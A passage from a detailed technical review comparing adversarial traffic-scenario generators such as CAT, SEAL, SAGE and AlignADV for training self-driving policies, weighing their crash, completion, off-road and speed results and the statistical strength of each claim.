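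The results on the 100 test scenes in log replay were:

| Training traffic | Crash rate | Route completion | Crashes per 100 full routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 19.89% | 72.91% | 27.3 |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.61% | 62.42% | 25.0 |
| Attacks fixed in advance | 17.15% | 68.89% | 24.9 |
| CAT | 13.43% | 72.47% | 18.5 |

The last column is the crash rate divided by route completion.

In this table, training against rule-based attacks lowered the crash rate by 4.3 percentage points and route completion by 10.5 points. Per full route driven, the resulting policy crashed nearly as often as the one trained on replay alone, so most of its apparent safety came from driving less of each route. Zhang and colleagues call this policy over-conservative. CAT lowered the crash rate by 6.5 points and route completion by less than half a point.

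CAT differs from the rule-based attacks in two ways, so the traffic prior may not explain the whole difference in results. It takes its paths from a model of human driving, and it keeps regenerating them. The attacks fixed in advance help to separate the two effects, assuming they came from the same path model, as the description suggests. Replacing the rule-based attacks with fixed attacks from the model recovered 6.5 points of completion, but the crash rate was 1.5 points higher. Regenerating the attacks during training recovered another 3.6 points of completion and lowered the crash rate by 3.7 points.

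The policy trained on fixed attacks still covered four points less of its route than the replay-only policy, so plausible paths alone did not prevent a drop in route coverage. This is probably because the fixed attacks targeted a human driver's path. A learning policy is often somewhere else, so it may have met badly timed manoeuvres that taught it little except to keep its distance. The spreads in the table's figures run from about 1 to 4 points and the test has only 100 scenes, so the order of the two middle rows could easily be luck. The ten-point loss from the rule-based attacks is harder to attribute to luck.

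#### Whether CAT's policy really kept its pace

The near-equal completion of CAT and plain replay is a little misleading, because CAT's lower crash rate should by itself have raised its completion.

If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, the replay-only policy must have covered 78.6% of the route in its crash-free episodes to reach its overall average. The same calculation gives 76.0% for CAT's policy, 72.8% for the policy trained on fixed attacks and 64.7% for the one trained on rule-based attacks. The gap between CAT's policy and the replay-only policy shrinks if crashes happen later, but it disappears only if they happen after more than about 78% of the route, which is unlikely in general. So CAT's policy probably made less progress in crash-free episodes, perhaps by two or three percentage points, although a difference that small is within the noise of the experiment.

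The loss could come from slower driving or from leaving the road, but Zhang and colleagues report neither speed nor the off-road rate for these policies. The off-road rate matters because swerving off the road also lowers the crash rate. In the retest by Stoler and colleagues, the CAT policy left the road more often than a policy trained without an adversary.

Later teams also got different route completion figures for CAT. Mei and colleagues found that it raised completion in replayed traffic by two points over plain replay. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), the SAGE paper, CAT covered only 67% of its routes, ten points less than SAGE.

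#### No control for variety

The four regimes don't show whether the benefit comes from the attacks or only from the added variety. CAT can use up to 12,800 opponent paths, 32 for each of the 400 scenes. The fixed attacks don't separate the two effects, because they add only one path per scene. A fifth regime could have had the opponent follow a path drawn at random according to DenseTNT's probabilities. If the resulting policy had matched CAT's 13.43%, the scoring rule would be unnecessary for ordinary traffic.

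### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues then ran CAT against each trained policy on the 100 test scenes. The replay-only policy had a crash rate of 43.33% and a route completion of 63.48%. The corresponding figures were 30.31% and 56.68% for the policy trained on rule-based attacks, 36.96% and 63.48% for fixed attacks, and 28.15% and 67.62% for CAT. The replay-only and fixed-attack policies have the same route completion and the same reported spread of 1.46 points, probably because of a copying error, so one of the two completion figures is unreliable.

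The 32.5% and 35% gains on CAT's project page are relative reductions in the crash rate, from 19.89% to 13.43% in replayed traffic and from 43.33% to 28.15% under attack. The absolute reduction was more than twice as large under attack, at 15.2 percentage points compared with 6.5.

The policy trained on rule-based attacks did almost as well here as CAT's, even though CAT's had trained on exactly this type of attack. Their crash rates differ by 2.2 points, less than the 3.3-point spread reported for the rule-based figure. Crude attacks apparently teach a policy to avoid collisions about as well as CAT's attacks do, but they also make it too cautious in ordinary driving, which crash rates under attack don't show.

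Stoler and colleagues object that tests like this one use the same generator for training and testing, so even unseen scenes contain a familiar kind of attack. The objection doesn't apply to the replay results, because no car in those scenes is trying to crash. The 6.5-point reduction is the more relevant of the two gains for judging how a policy behaves among ordinary drivers.

### From replayed scenes to real roads

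Zhang and colleagues conclude that their evaluation "shows promise for transferring to real-world settings", because the test scenes come from real roads and contain complex interactions. This conclusion has some support, since the policies had never seen the 100 test scenes and human drivers produced all the movements in them. Mei and colleagues later found a smaller reduction, from 18.65% to 15.95%.

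The scenes are a narrow sample of driving, however. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code select recordings from WOMD's interactive files that last 9.1 seconds and have exactly two vehicles labelled as objects of interest, the ego vehicle and the opponent. This excludes scenes in which the recording car interacted mainly with a pedestrian or a cyclist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary covers only vehicles and that attacks by pedestrians and cyclists would need a different prediction model. It is unknown how CAT's policy would treat someone waiting at a crossing.

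Nine seconds is also too short to show how much delay excessive caution causes. A car that would merge at second 12 gets the same score as one that would still be waiting a minute later.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the CAT policy observes the distances to surrounding objects but not their speeds. This limits what it can learn from an attacker, because unless it combines several readings, it cannot tell whether an oncoming car is speeding up or slowing to give way. Their project page shows that the policy learns to keep away from a car turning left across its path. That is a good response to an attacker, but a policy that cannot recognise when a driver is about to yield would have to keep away from that driver too.

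Neither CAT's policy nor the baseline trained without adversaries could learn to rely on other drivers' courtesy, because replayed cars never make room for the ego vehicle. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether adversarial training removes that reliance.

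## Testing the trained policies on difficult scenes that really happened: SEAL

A policy trained against CAT's attacks may survive more of them because it has learned to drive defensively, or only because it has learned the habits of one attacker. For example, CAT's opponent never leaves its chosen path, so a policy could learn to dodge once and then ignore the opponent, which would work badly around a driver who also swerves. A test with only attackers also shows little about how a policy drives among people who are trying not to crash.

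Stoler and colleagues therefore tested each policy on attacks from several generators and on difficult real situations that human drivers had gotten through. Their 2025 paper in a robotics journal also introduced their own adversary, SEAL (Skill-Enabled Adversary Learning).

### Choosing the hard scenes

The hard scenes come from WOMD, and the team picked them with a scoring method from its earlier work. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, give every road user in a recording an individual score I and a separate score S for its dealings with each other road user. The individual score covers speed, acceleration, jerk and how unusual the path is. The pair score covers time to collision, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the braking needed to avoid a crash, and how closely two road users follow each other through the same spot. Each measure counts at its most dangerous value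 during the recording. The total for road user i is

$$\text{score}_i = I_i + \sum_{j \neq i} S_{ij}$$

A scene can look harmless on these measures because somebody braked in time. SafeShift therefore also computes what would have happened if that road user had continued along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while the others moved as recorded. It uses the higher of the two totals as the scene's score.

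SEAL builds its hard test set from scenes in which Waymo had labelled two road users as interacting. It keeps the scenes where the pair's scores fell in the top fifth across WOMD, and draws 100 of them at random. The policy under test replaces whichever of the two had the higher score, and all other road users move as recorded.

A score in the top fifth is not very rare, so these scenes show everyday difficulties rather than accidents. They suit the question about ordinary drivers better than any generated attack does. But the formula adds up a road user's interactions with all its neighbours, so it favours crowded scenes, which have more replayed cars that cannot brake for the ego vehicle.

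### SEAL's adversary

SEAL starts from the same 32 candidate paths as CAT but ranks them differently. A neural network predicts two quantities for each path:

$$f_{coll} = e^{-d_{min}/b}, \qquad f_{diff} = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{b}\sum_t \delta_t}$$

Here d_min is the smallest distance between the two cars, δ_t is how far apart the ego vehicle's positions at time t are in two successive runs, and b is 8. The closeness score f_coll approaches 1 as the cars approach each other. The deviation score f_diff approaches 1 when the ego vehicle has to drive differently from the previous run. SEAL adds the two scores, averages the sum over the ego vehicle's last five runs and picks the path with the highest average. An opponent can therefore score well by forcing a hard brake or a swerve, while CAT's rule is based only on collisions.

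The deviation score may distinguish less than Stoler and colleagues intended. If the sum runs over 80 steps of a tenth of a second, an average shift of 30 centimetres gives a score of 0.95, and a shift of one metre gives almost 1. A nudge and an emergency stop would then score nearly the same, and the ranking would depend mostly on the closeness score.

SEAL's opponent also reacts. It first follows the chosen path exactly, then switches to a learned policy that responds to the ego vehicle, a fixed time before the expected moment of greatest danger. This policy combines "skills", which are one-second sequences of steering and acceleration. Stoler and colleagues labelled a skill adversarial if it started within two seconds before a collision, discarded skills that came just before a car left the road, and treated the rest as benign. The opponent favours adversarial skills. In one published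 example, it slows down to let the ego vehicle catch up, then moves away at the last moment and causes a near miss.

Stoler and colleagues call these skills human-like. Driving in short manoeuvres does resemble how people drive, but these manoeuvres came from simulated cars following IDM, not from recordings of people.

#### GOOSE

The comparison also includes GOOSE, an adversary with no model of human driving. Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues (2024) built it to test lane-keeping systems, not to train driving policies. A reinforcement learning agent describes another car's whole path as a smooth curve with five control points. It shifts the points, simulates the scene and uses the outcome to shift them again. In the braking scenario, it tries to reduce the distance to the ego vehicle to zero while keeping acceleration within 8 m/s² and steering within 0.7 radians, about 40 degrees. Those limits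 rule out physically absurd driving but allow much that no ordinary driver would do.

Stoler and colleagues used GOOSE outside its original purpose. They trained it against an IDM driver and, to match the other methods, gave it five adjustments per scene, whereas Ransiek and colleagues had allowed up to 200. Its poor results below are therefore weak evidence about GOOSE itself, but they show how training against a crude adversary can affect a policy.

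### Results on ordinary and hard scenes

The tested policies all trained the same way, except for the adversary they faced. Each policy combines benign skills from the same library with a learned correction, and each trained for a million steps on 400 WOMD scenes. The team trained four copies of each policy and reported the median for each measure separately, so the rows may not add up to 1.

| Training | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: crash | Ordinary: off-road | Hard: success | Hard: crash | Hard: off-road |
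|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GOOSE | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| CAT | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| SEAL | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

On ordinary scenes, CAT lowered the crash rate by 6 points. Zhang and colleagues found a 6.5-point drop with a different learning algorithm, so this part of their result seems to hold up. But the off-road rate, which they did not report, rose by 8 points, and the success rate barely changed. Stoler and colleagues count crossing a yellow median line as leaving the road, so some of the additional off-road failures may be swerves toward oncoming traffic.

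The policy trained with SEAL reached the same crash rate without the extra off-road failures, and it completed 11 more scenes per hundred than the policy trained without an adversary.

On the hard scenes, training against two of the three adversaries gave a lower success rate than training without one. The policy trained against CAT crashed exactly as often as the policy trained without an adversary, and left the road more often. Under attack, however, it crashed less often than that policy, whether the attacks came from GOOSE (0.27 against 0.37), CAT (0.32 against 0.46) or SEAL (0.34 against 0.50). It had therefore learned to avoid cars that were aiming at it, not only those steered by CAT, but this skill apparently helped little in crowded traffic among people.

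Even under attack, CAT's policy went off-road more often than the policy trained without an adversary, by 15 to 18 percentage points against each of the three generators. It also never completed more scenes, even against CAT's own attacks, where both policies succeeded 32% of the time.

The differences on hard scenes are small for a test of 100 scenes. Assuming independent results, CAT's 4-point deficit is about 0.6 standard errors and SEAL's 10-point lead is about 1.5. Stoler and colleagues say that SEAL raised success by an average of 21.5% over the best alternative in each of five settings. This is a relative gain, and the average absolute gain is about 7 points.

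All of these policies also drive poorly. A car that repeated the recorded path succeeded in every ordinary scene and 97% of the hard ones, while the best learned policy succeeded in 59% and 38%, respectively.

The success rate does not measure progress. Stoler and colleagues list three ways for an episode to end (arriving, crashing or leaving the road), and running out of time is not among them. Unless time-outs count under one of those three, a car that hesitates for several seconds and then merges cleanly counts as a full success.

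#### Two repetitions

*RCG*, by the same group, repeated the experiment, apparently with new training runs, because four runs with a median success of 59% could not have the average and spread it reports for SEAL on ordinary scenes. On hard scenes, the average success rate was 29.0% without an adversary, 23.0% with GOOSE, 29.5% with CAT and 36.5% with SEAL. CAT no longer did worse than training without an adversary. SEAL's lead over no adversary shrank from 10 points to 7.5 on hard scenes and from 11 to 4.7 on ordinary ones. Based on the spread between training runs, each lead is about 1.3 standard errors.

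Averaged over seven test settings, five of them with attacks, CAT's policy again crashed less often and left the road more often than the policy trained without an adversary. The differences were 10.5 and 9.8 percentage points, respectively.

Kim and Choi (2026), an outside team, also compared the methods in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*. They trained policies on 1,000 scenes from each and tested them on 200 ordinary scenes and on hard scenes selected with SafeShift. Completion on ordinary scenes was nearly the same, at 0.68 with unmodified recordings, 0.67 with CAT and 0.69 with SEAL. On hard scenes, it was 0.35 with SEAL, compared with 0.30 with unmodified recordings and 0.29 with CAT. The crash rate on hard scenes was also lowest with SEAL, at 0.27, compared with 0.32 with unmodified recordings and 0.33 with CAT.

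Kim and Choi were promoting their own method, but they had no obvious stake in whether SEAL beat CAT. If the 1,000 scenes were fixed in advance, though, neither adversary could adapt to the policy, which would have handicapped both. Kim and Choi's completion figure is also a little unclear. They define it as the share of scenes finished without a failure, but on ordinary scenes that share and the two failure rates add up to more than 100%.

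Together, the three experiments make it fairly likely that SEAL helps somewhat on hard scenes, but they provide little evidence of a large benefit in ordinary traffic.

### Whether a more human adversary teaches better driving

Stoler and colleagues attribute SEAL's advantage to a more realistic opponent. They compared each adversary's movements with those of the same cars in the original recordings, using the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into another. The distance, averaged over turning rate, acceleration and leaving the road, was 0.401 for GOOSE, 0.167 for CAT and 0.108 for SEAL. Success on hard scenes rose in the same order, from 0.19 to 0.24 to 0.38.

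Three adversaries are too few to establish much about the effect of realism. If realism had no effect, the three success rates would still fall in the predicted order one time in six. The adversaries also differ in other ways, since only SEAL reacts to the ego vehicle or gets credit for forcing it to change course. The turning-rate distance was practically identical for all three, so the realism ranking comes from acceleration and, in GOOSE's case, from driving off the road.

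*RCG* adds two more adversaries, one using the CAT pipeline and the other the SEAL pipeline, but both select the path that most resembles unsafe driving, as learned partly from 144 filmed crashes. The table below orders the adversaries by how much their acceleration differs from that of the recorded drivers. Success is averaged over four runs.

| Training traffic | Acceleration distance | Success, ordinary scenes | Success, hard scenes |
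|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE | 0.617 | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| CAT | 0.291 | 50.5% | 29.5% |
| CAT with crash-based selection | 0.281 | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| SEAL | 0.160 | 54.5% | 36.5% |
| SEAL with crash-based selection | 0.117 | 55.5% | 36.5% |
| Unmodified recordings | 0.032 | 49.8% | 29.0% |

Among the five adversaries, policies did better when trained against those with more human acceleration, with one tie. Five adversaries are stronger evidence than three, although these five are two pipelines with variations, plus GOOSE. The last row breaks the pattern. Recordings are the most human traffic possible, yet a policy trained on them alone did no better than the one trained against CAT. If realism matters, it must be in combination with something that recordings rarely contain, such as danger or a driver who responds.

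The realism measure is also uncertain. *RCG* calls the distances a rough proxy and drops the off-road component because drivers in real crashes often leave the road. Kim and Choi used different measures and found SEAL no more realistic than CAT. SEAL's opponent left the road in 19.1% of their scenes, compared with 12.3% for CAT's, and CAT's speeds and accelerations were marginally closer to the recordings. Their SEAL-trained policy still did better on hard scenes, so realism may not explain its advantage.

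SEAL's reactions are a plausible alternative. In an ablation, Stoler and colleagues gave the adversary CAT's selection rule, then a fixed path, then benign skills in place of adversarial ones. They report that the full version produced the best policy in all five settings. The adversary is also the only car in these training scenes that reacts to the ego vehicle. It reacts as an attacker, though, so a policy can learn from it that hesitating has consequences, but not that most drivers will make room.

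### The merge

One hard scene shows what could go wrong among ordinary drivers. In the recording, a human merges safely into the lane on the right, with another car close behind. The GOOSE-trained car merges too early and crashes. The CAT-trained car starts later but hesitates and slows down, and the car behind runs into it. The SEAL-trained car waits for a large enough gap and merges smoothly.

The trade-off hypothesis predicts the CAT-trained car's behaviour. Merging works because the driver behind expects the merging car either to go or to wait, and a car that starts and then slows down does neither. A policy trained against many attackers may have learned to slow down whenever another car comes close.

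But the car behind is a replayed recording, so it would have hit the hesitating car even if a human could easily have braked in time. The follower needs to brake at roughly Δv²/2g, where Δv is the speed difference and g the gap. If the merging car has slowed to 7 m/s and the follower is doing 12 m/s, a gap of 7 metres requires braking at 1.8 m/s², which most drivers would do without thinking, so the crash is an artefact of the simulation. A gap of 2 metres requires over 6 m/s², close to an emergency stop, so the policy has probably caused a real accident. SafeShift already computes the braking needed to avoid a crash, so a researcher could sort the rear-end collisions this way, but Stoler and colleagues report only totals.

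The example also includes no car trained without an adversary, which might have hesitated in the same place. Stoler and colleagues chose it to illustrate SEAL's strengths, and the group's next paper, *RCG*, uses selected scenes to illustrate SEAL's weaknesses. In one unmodified hard scene, a SEAL-trained car overreacts to a human driver's ordinary merge and crashes into a third vehicle. In another, it takes a double left turn too wide and leaves the road. These scenes show that a car trained against SEAL can still overreact, but a few selected scenes cannot show how often any of these policies does so.

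### How human the policies themselves are

Stoler and colleagues applied their distance measures to the ego vehicles as well, averaged over all five test settings:

| Distance from human driving | Recorded path | No adversary | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.269 | 3.041 | 3.052 | 3.050 | 3.074 |
| Leaving the road | 0.004 | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.374 | 0.270 |
| Turning rate | 0.014 | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.146 |

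Every learned policy's acceleration and braking were about eleven times further from human driving than the replayed path's. Adversarial training is not the cause, because the policy trained without an adversary scored practically the same. The more likely causes are shared by all four policies, such as skills taken from IDM cars and a correction that can change the controls ten times a second. MetaDrive's default reward, if the team used it, also has no penalty for abrupt driving.

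Stoler and colleagues read SEAL's slightly higher acceleration figure as a sign of stronger braking in dangerous situations. The difference from the policy trained without an adversary is about 1%, too small to support that reading or to show that adversarial training makes driving less comfortable. The baseline is so jerky that a moderate loss of smoothness could easily go unnoticed.

Training against an adversary seems to matter on only one measure, leaving the road. All three adversarially trained policies were further from human behaviour than the policy trained without an adversary, CAT's by the most and SEAL's only slightly.

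## Milder attacks and attacks that can be survived: SAGE, Adv-BMT and AlignADV

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (SAGE) contains evidence that training against CAT can make a policy slower in general, so the CAT-trained car in SEAL's example, which started a merge and then slowed down, may not be an isolated failure. The team trained driving policies on 300 WOMD scenes and tested them on 70 others, once as recorded and once with attacks from SAGE at full strength.

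| Test traffic | Training traffic | Reward | Route completion | Crash rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Replay only | 50.16 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 9.03 |
| Ordinary | CAT | 46.81 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 7.21 |
| Ordinary | SAGE | 51.99 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 9.27 |
| SAGE attacks | Replay only | 41.32 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 8.77 |
| SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks | 32.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 5.99 |
| SAGE attacks | CAT | 37.70 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 6.85 |
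| SAGE attacks | SAGE | 45.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 8.98 |

In ordinary traffic, the CAT-trained policy drove a fifth slower than the policy trained on replay alone. If the speeds are in metres per second, it would fall about 16 metres behind in nine seconds.

Route completion reflects only part of this loss. It fell by only 7% in relative terms while speed fell by 20%, so the CAT-trained policy's episodes must have lasted about 17% longer.

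The CAT-trained policy drove slowly, but its ride was no smoother. Under attack, its average jerk was 31.83, compared with 30.42 for the replay-only policy and 28.85 for the SAGE-trained one. The gap between CAT and replay is only slightly larger than the spread reported for each figure, so it is weak evidence that CAT training makes driving rougher.

The loss of completion is less certain than the loss of speed. CAT lowered completion in ordinary traffic by 5 points in the SAGE experiments but raised it by 2 points in the AlignADV experiments, although Yuewen Mei and Tong Nie led both projects. With 70 test scenes, a 5-point drop amounts to three or four scenes. A few unlucky scenes are less likely to explain the loss of speed, because every scene contributes to it and the gap was about as large under attack (22%) as in ordinary traffic.

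### Setting the strength of an attack

Like CAT, SAGE starts from DenseTNT, but it retrains the model on comparisons between the 32 paths proposed for each scene. A path that crosses the edge of the road or hits a background vehicle loses to any path that does neither. The remaining paths compete on a score that weighs danger against realism:

$$R = w_{adv}R_{adv} - w_{real}P_{real}$$

If the path hits the ego vehicle at time t out of a total of T, the danger term R_adv is 10(1 − t/T). Otherwise it is e^(−0.2d), where d is the smallest distance between the two cars in metres. The penalty P_real grows when the opponent accelerates or brakes at more than about 7 m/s², corners too hard or spins almost on the spot. Retraining makes the winner of each comparison more probable and the loser less probable.

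The team does this twice. One copy of the model gives danger a weight of 0.9 and realism a weight of 0.1, and the other copy swaps the two. Since both copies are the same network with different parameters θ, the team can blend them by averaging each parameter:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{real} + \lambda\,\theta_{adv}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the realistic copy and 1 gives the aggressive one. Values in between blend the two without further training. The copies can be averaged, unlike two unrelated networks, because they started from the same model and probably stayed close to it. In the team's measurements, the blended models scored at least as well as a straight line between the two copies' scores would predict.

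The blend controls how dangerous the attacks are. Against a car that repeated its recorded path, SAGE caused a crash in 16% of scenes with no weight on danger, 50% with half weight and 76% with full weight. CAT caused a crash in 95%. Against a reinforcement learning policy trained without an adversary, SAGE with full weight on danger caused almost as many crashes as CAT (28% and 30%), but its adversarial car crossed solid lines far less often.

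SAGE's opponent is more human than CAT's on some measures, but not on acceleration. At full strength, its accelerations were at a distance of 2.10 from those of the recorded drivers, compared with 1.56 for CAT. The team's explanation is that SAGE discovers rare but coherent behaviour. The penalty also tolerates braking at 6 m/s², which is already close to an emergency stop.

During training, λ rises steadily, and so does the share of episodes that contain an attack, from 10% at the start to 90% by the halfway point. The weight on danger in the final choice of path rises from 0.5 to 1. The SAGE-trained policy therefore learns ordinary driving first and faces severe attacks only later, but by the end of training those attacks are frequent.

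The results don't show whether SAGE's advantage comes from the more plausible attacks or from this schedule. The team credits the schedule with preserving ordinary driving skills, but the ablations in the main paper compare ways of retraining the generator and of keeping its paths on the road. Training a policy against CAT's attacks on the same schedule would separate the two explanations, but the description of the baselines doesn't make clear whether the CAT-trained policy used such a schedule.

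The crash rates are also imprecise because there are only 70 test scenes. In ordinary traffic, SAGE's 7-point improvement over replay is about one standard error if the results are independent.

SAGE's full-strength attacks are familiar to the SAGE-trained policy, so the team also tested every policy on attacks from CAT and from the rule-based generator. In each test, the policy trained on that type of attack had the lowest crash rate. The SAGE-trained policy had the second-lowest in both, at 30.7% against CAT's attacks and 33.4% against the rule-based ones, and the highest route completion. The policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed in 29.3% of scenes with those attacks but completed only 56% of its route.

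#### Leaving the road under attack

The team's cost measure adds one point for each crash or departure from the road. If every episode ends at the first such event, subtracting the crash rate from the average cost gives roughly the off-road rate. Under SAGE's attacks, the off-road rate is then about 24% for the replay-only policy, 30% for the policy trained with SAGE, 33% for the one trained with CAT and 39% for the one trained with rule-based attacks. All three kinds of adversarial training therefore seem to have replaced some crashes with swerves off the road, SAGE's least of all.

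### What a policy learns from a crash it cannot avoid

SAGE restricts its opponent to plausible paths, but it gives a higher danger score to early crashes, which the team describes as harder to avoid. Mei and colleagues point out that a path can make sense for the attacker and still leave the ego vehicle no reasonable way to escape. Every action then ends in a crash, so the policy can't learn from the reward which action was better. They argue that training on such scenes makes the policy drive too conservatively.

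The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the crash came at the same moment whatever the policy did, a reward for distance would favour driving faster until then. A policy learns caution from unavoidable crashes only if approaching more slowly would have prevented them.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 12 m/s and an oncoming car turns across its path 8 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 12 metres to stop, so it hits the other car at nearly 7 m/s. The policy can avoid the collision only by approaching the junction 18% slower, at 9.8 m/s, which would let it stop in exactly 8 metres. If it can't tell which oncoming car will turn, it has to approach all of them at that speed. Human drivers rarely turn across someone's path at 8 metres, so among them the slower approach mostly adds travel time.

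The speeds in the SAGE experiment fit this account, since policies drove more slowly when trained against attacks that more often hit a car that didn't react. Against a car that repeated its recorded path, the rule-based attacks caused a collision in every scene, CAT's in 95% of scenes and SAGE's in 76%. When tested under attack, the policies trained against them averaged speeds of 5.99, 6.85 and 8.98 respectively.

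This is only suggestive, because three adversaries could end up in that order by chance. The hit rates also measure how well an attack is aimed, not whether a driver who reacts could survive it.

### Attacks that an expert driver can survive

AlignADV directly tests whether a scenario can be survived. Mei and colleagues call a scenario solvable if at least one possible driving policy can get through it safely. Since nobody can try every policy, they use a single rule-based expert as a stand-in.

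The expert is privileged, meaning it knows the exact future position of every other vehicle, which no real driver does. It simulates its own path and checks whether its outline will overlap with another car's. If the threat comes from the front or the side, it brakes. If a car is approaching fast from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. An attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of the route.

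This standard is lenient because the expert can start braking before a human could know that anything was wrong. The expert might well be able to avoid the car that turned across the junction at 8 metres, so attacks that teach a policy to approach junctions slowly can remain in the training set.

The standard is also strict because the expert follows its lane, has no rule for steering around a threat, and fails if it survives by waiting so long that it covers less than 85% of the route. A driver who blocks a merge without hitting anyone could therefore make a scene "unsolvable". Removing such scenes probably helps protect progress along the route, but it also removes some practice in waiting for people who do not yield.

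#### Retraining the attacker

The expert drives against each of DenseTNT's candidate paths. If a scene has both solvable and unsolvable paths, the program pairs a solvable one, the winner τ_w, with an unsolvable one, the loser τ_l. It leaves out scenes in which every path is solvable. If none is solvable, the winner is the path that lets the expert get further, provided the difference is more than 2% of the route.

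The team then retrains DenseTNT with direct preference optimization, a technique developed for language models that SAGE also adapts. It minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_{ref}(\tau_w)} - \beta\log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_{ref}(\tau_l)}\right)$$

G is the probability the retrained model assigns to a path, G_ref is the probability the original model assigns to it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05. The loss falls when the retrained model assigns a higher probability to the solvable path than the original model did, or a lower probability to the unsolvable one.

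The number of unsolvable cases fell from 606 to 20, and the share of solvable paths rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks did not become much milder, with the smallest time to collision averaging 0.582 seconds before retraining and 0.577 seconds after. The paths were about as varied as before. In the published examples, the original model sends a car sideways into the ego vehicle from the next lane, while the retrained model produces aggressive cut-ins and risky left turns.

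The 606 cases could all come from 19 scenes or be spread over all 480, so it is hard to tell how much they harmed CAT's training. The new count apparently also includes the scenes used for retraining, so it doesn't show how well the retrained model would avoid unsolvable attacks in unfamiliar scenes.

### Whether survivable attacks protect progress

Mei and colleagues compared four ways of training and tested each policy on their 98 held-out scenes. CAT was the version without a solvability filter. The full method adds a new way of choosing training scenes.

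| Training | Ordinary: crash rate | Ordinary: completion | Attacked: crash rate | Attacked: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

Comparing the CAT and solvable-attack rows is the most direct test of the claim about unsolvable attacks. Removing unsolvable attacks raised completion by 2.1 points in ordinary traffic and 2.4 points under attack, and lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by 1.2 points, about one scene out of 98.

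Most of the gain in ordinary completion seems to come from driving further along the route in episodes without a crash. If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, completion in crash-free episodes was about 81% for replay only, 82% for CAT and 84% for both versions with solvable attacks. Choosing scenes by predicted failure then reduced crashes without changing this figure much. The off-road rate, estimated as before from the average cost, was between 28% and 30% for all four, so the policies did not avoid crashes by leaving the road more often.

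However, the CAT-trained policy in this experiment made more progress than the replay-only policy. The ablation therefore supports the claim that training on survivable attacks leads to more progress than training on unfiltered ones, but it doesn't show that unsolvable attacks made the policy more timid than one trained without attackers. Mei and colleagues do not report speed, the measure that showed such timidity most clearly in the SAGE experiment.

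The team also emphasises training time. The policy trained on solvable attacks got its crash rate below 16% after 692,842 steps, and the full method did so after 564,274, 40.6% fewer than CAT's 950,002. But CAT's final crash rate was 15.95%, so it only just reached the 16% threshold near the end of the million steps. A threshold of 17% might have produced a much smaller difference. The 75% threshold for route completion has a similar problem, since CAT finished at 75.73%.

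#### Choosing scenes by predicted failure

The full method keeps a library of the recorded scenes and up to five attacked variants of each. A separate network predicts the current policy's probability of success in every scene, and the chance of choosing a scene for practice is proportional to

$$W = 1 - \hat p$$

where p̂ is the predicted probability of success. A scene with a 30% chance of success comes up seven times as often as one with a 90% chance.

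Running the policy through the whole library would take too long, so the network predicts outcomes from two kinds of information. One is a "behavioural fingerprint", the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 standard situations. The other is the policy's intended actions at 20 moments from an earlier run through the scene, with estimates of how well those actions would turn out. The network makes new predictions every 25,000 training steps. It classified 73% of outcomes correctly, and 88.5% of the cases it ranked most likely to fail did fail.

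This method of choosing scenes depends on the solvability filter, because a scene that nobody can survive has a success probability of zero and therefore the highest possible weight throughout training. Without the filter, the policy would spend much of its training time on crashes it could not learn to avoid.

Training on scenes chosen at random from the solvable attacks gave a crash rate of 14.79% in ordinary traffic, and the full method's rate was 3 points lower. Two simpler ways of choosing from the same attacks made little difference. Choosing by the policy's past results gave 14.85%, and choosing by fixed measures of complexity and risk gave 14.70%. The fixed measures also lowered route completion by 3.4 points, so extra practice on scenes that merely look dangerous may make a policy complete less of its route.

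The improvement with the full method may not depend on the attacks. The library also contains unmodified recordings, so the policy gets extra practice on ordinary scenes that it handles badly. None of the reported versions applies the same selection to replayed scenes alone, which would show how much of the gain comes from this extra practice. The gain is also uncertain, because the 6.9-point drop from replay only to the full method is about 1.3 standard errors for 98 independent scenes.

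### More varied attacks

In *Adv-BMT*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the attacks more varied instead of weakening them or keeping only those that could be survived.

Adv-BMT adds a new attacking car to the scene and chooses the crash first, including its time, the angle of impact and the attacker's speed. A motion model trained to predict traffic forwards and backwards in time then works back from the crash in half-second steps to find a path that leads to it. Rules reject attackers that mostly wait in place for the ego vehicle or that turn too sharply. In one version, the other cars also respond to the attacker.

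Adv-BMT's attacks are no milder than CAT's. Liu and colleagues used each method to redirect a vehicle already in the scene so that it attacked a car following its recorded path. Adv-BMT caused a crash every time, and CAT did so 47% of the time. Adv-BMT's attacker also hit other road users more often, in 39% of cases compared with 27%. The main difference is that Adv-BMT's attacks vary more, since CAT produced nearly the same attack each time it ran on a scene.

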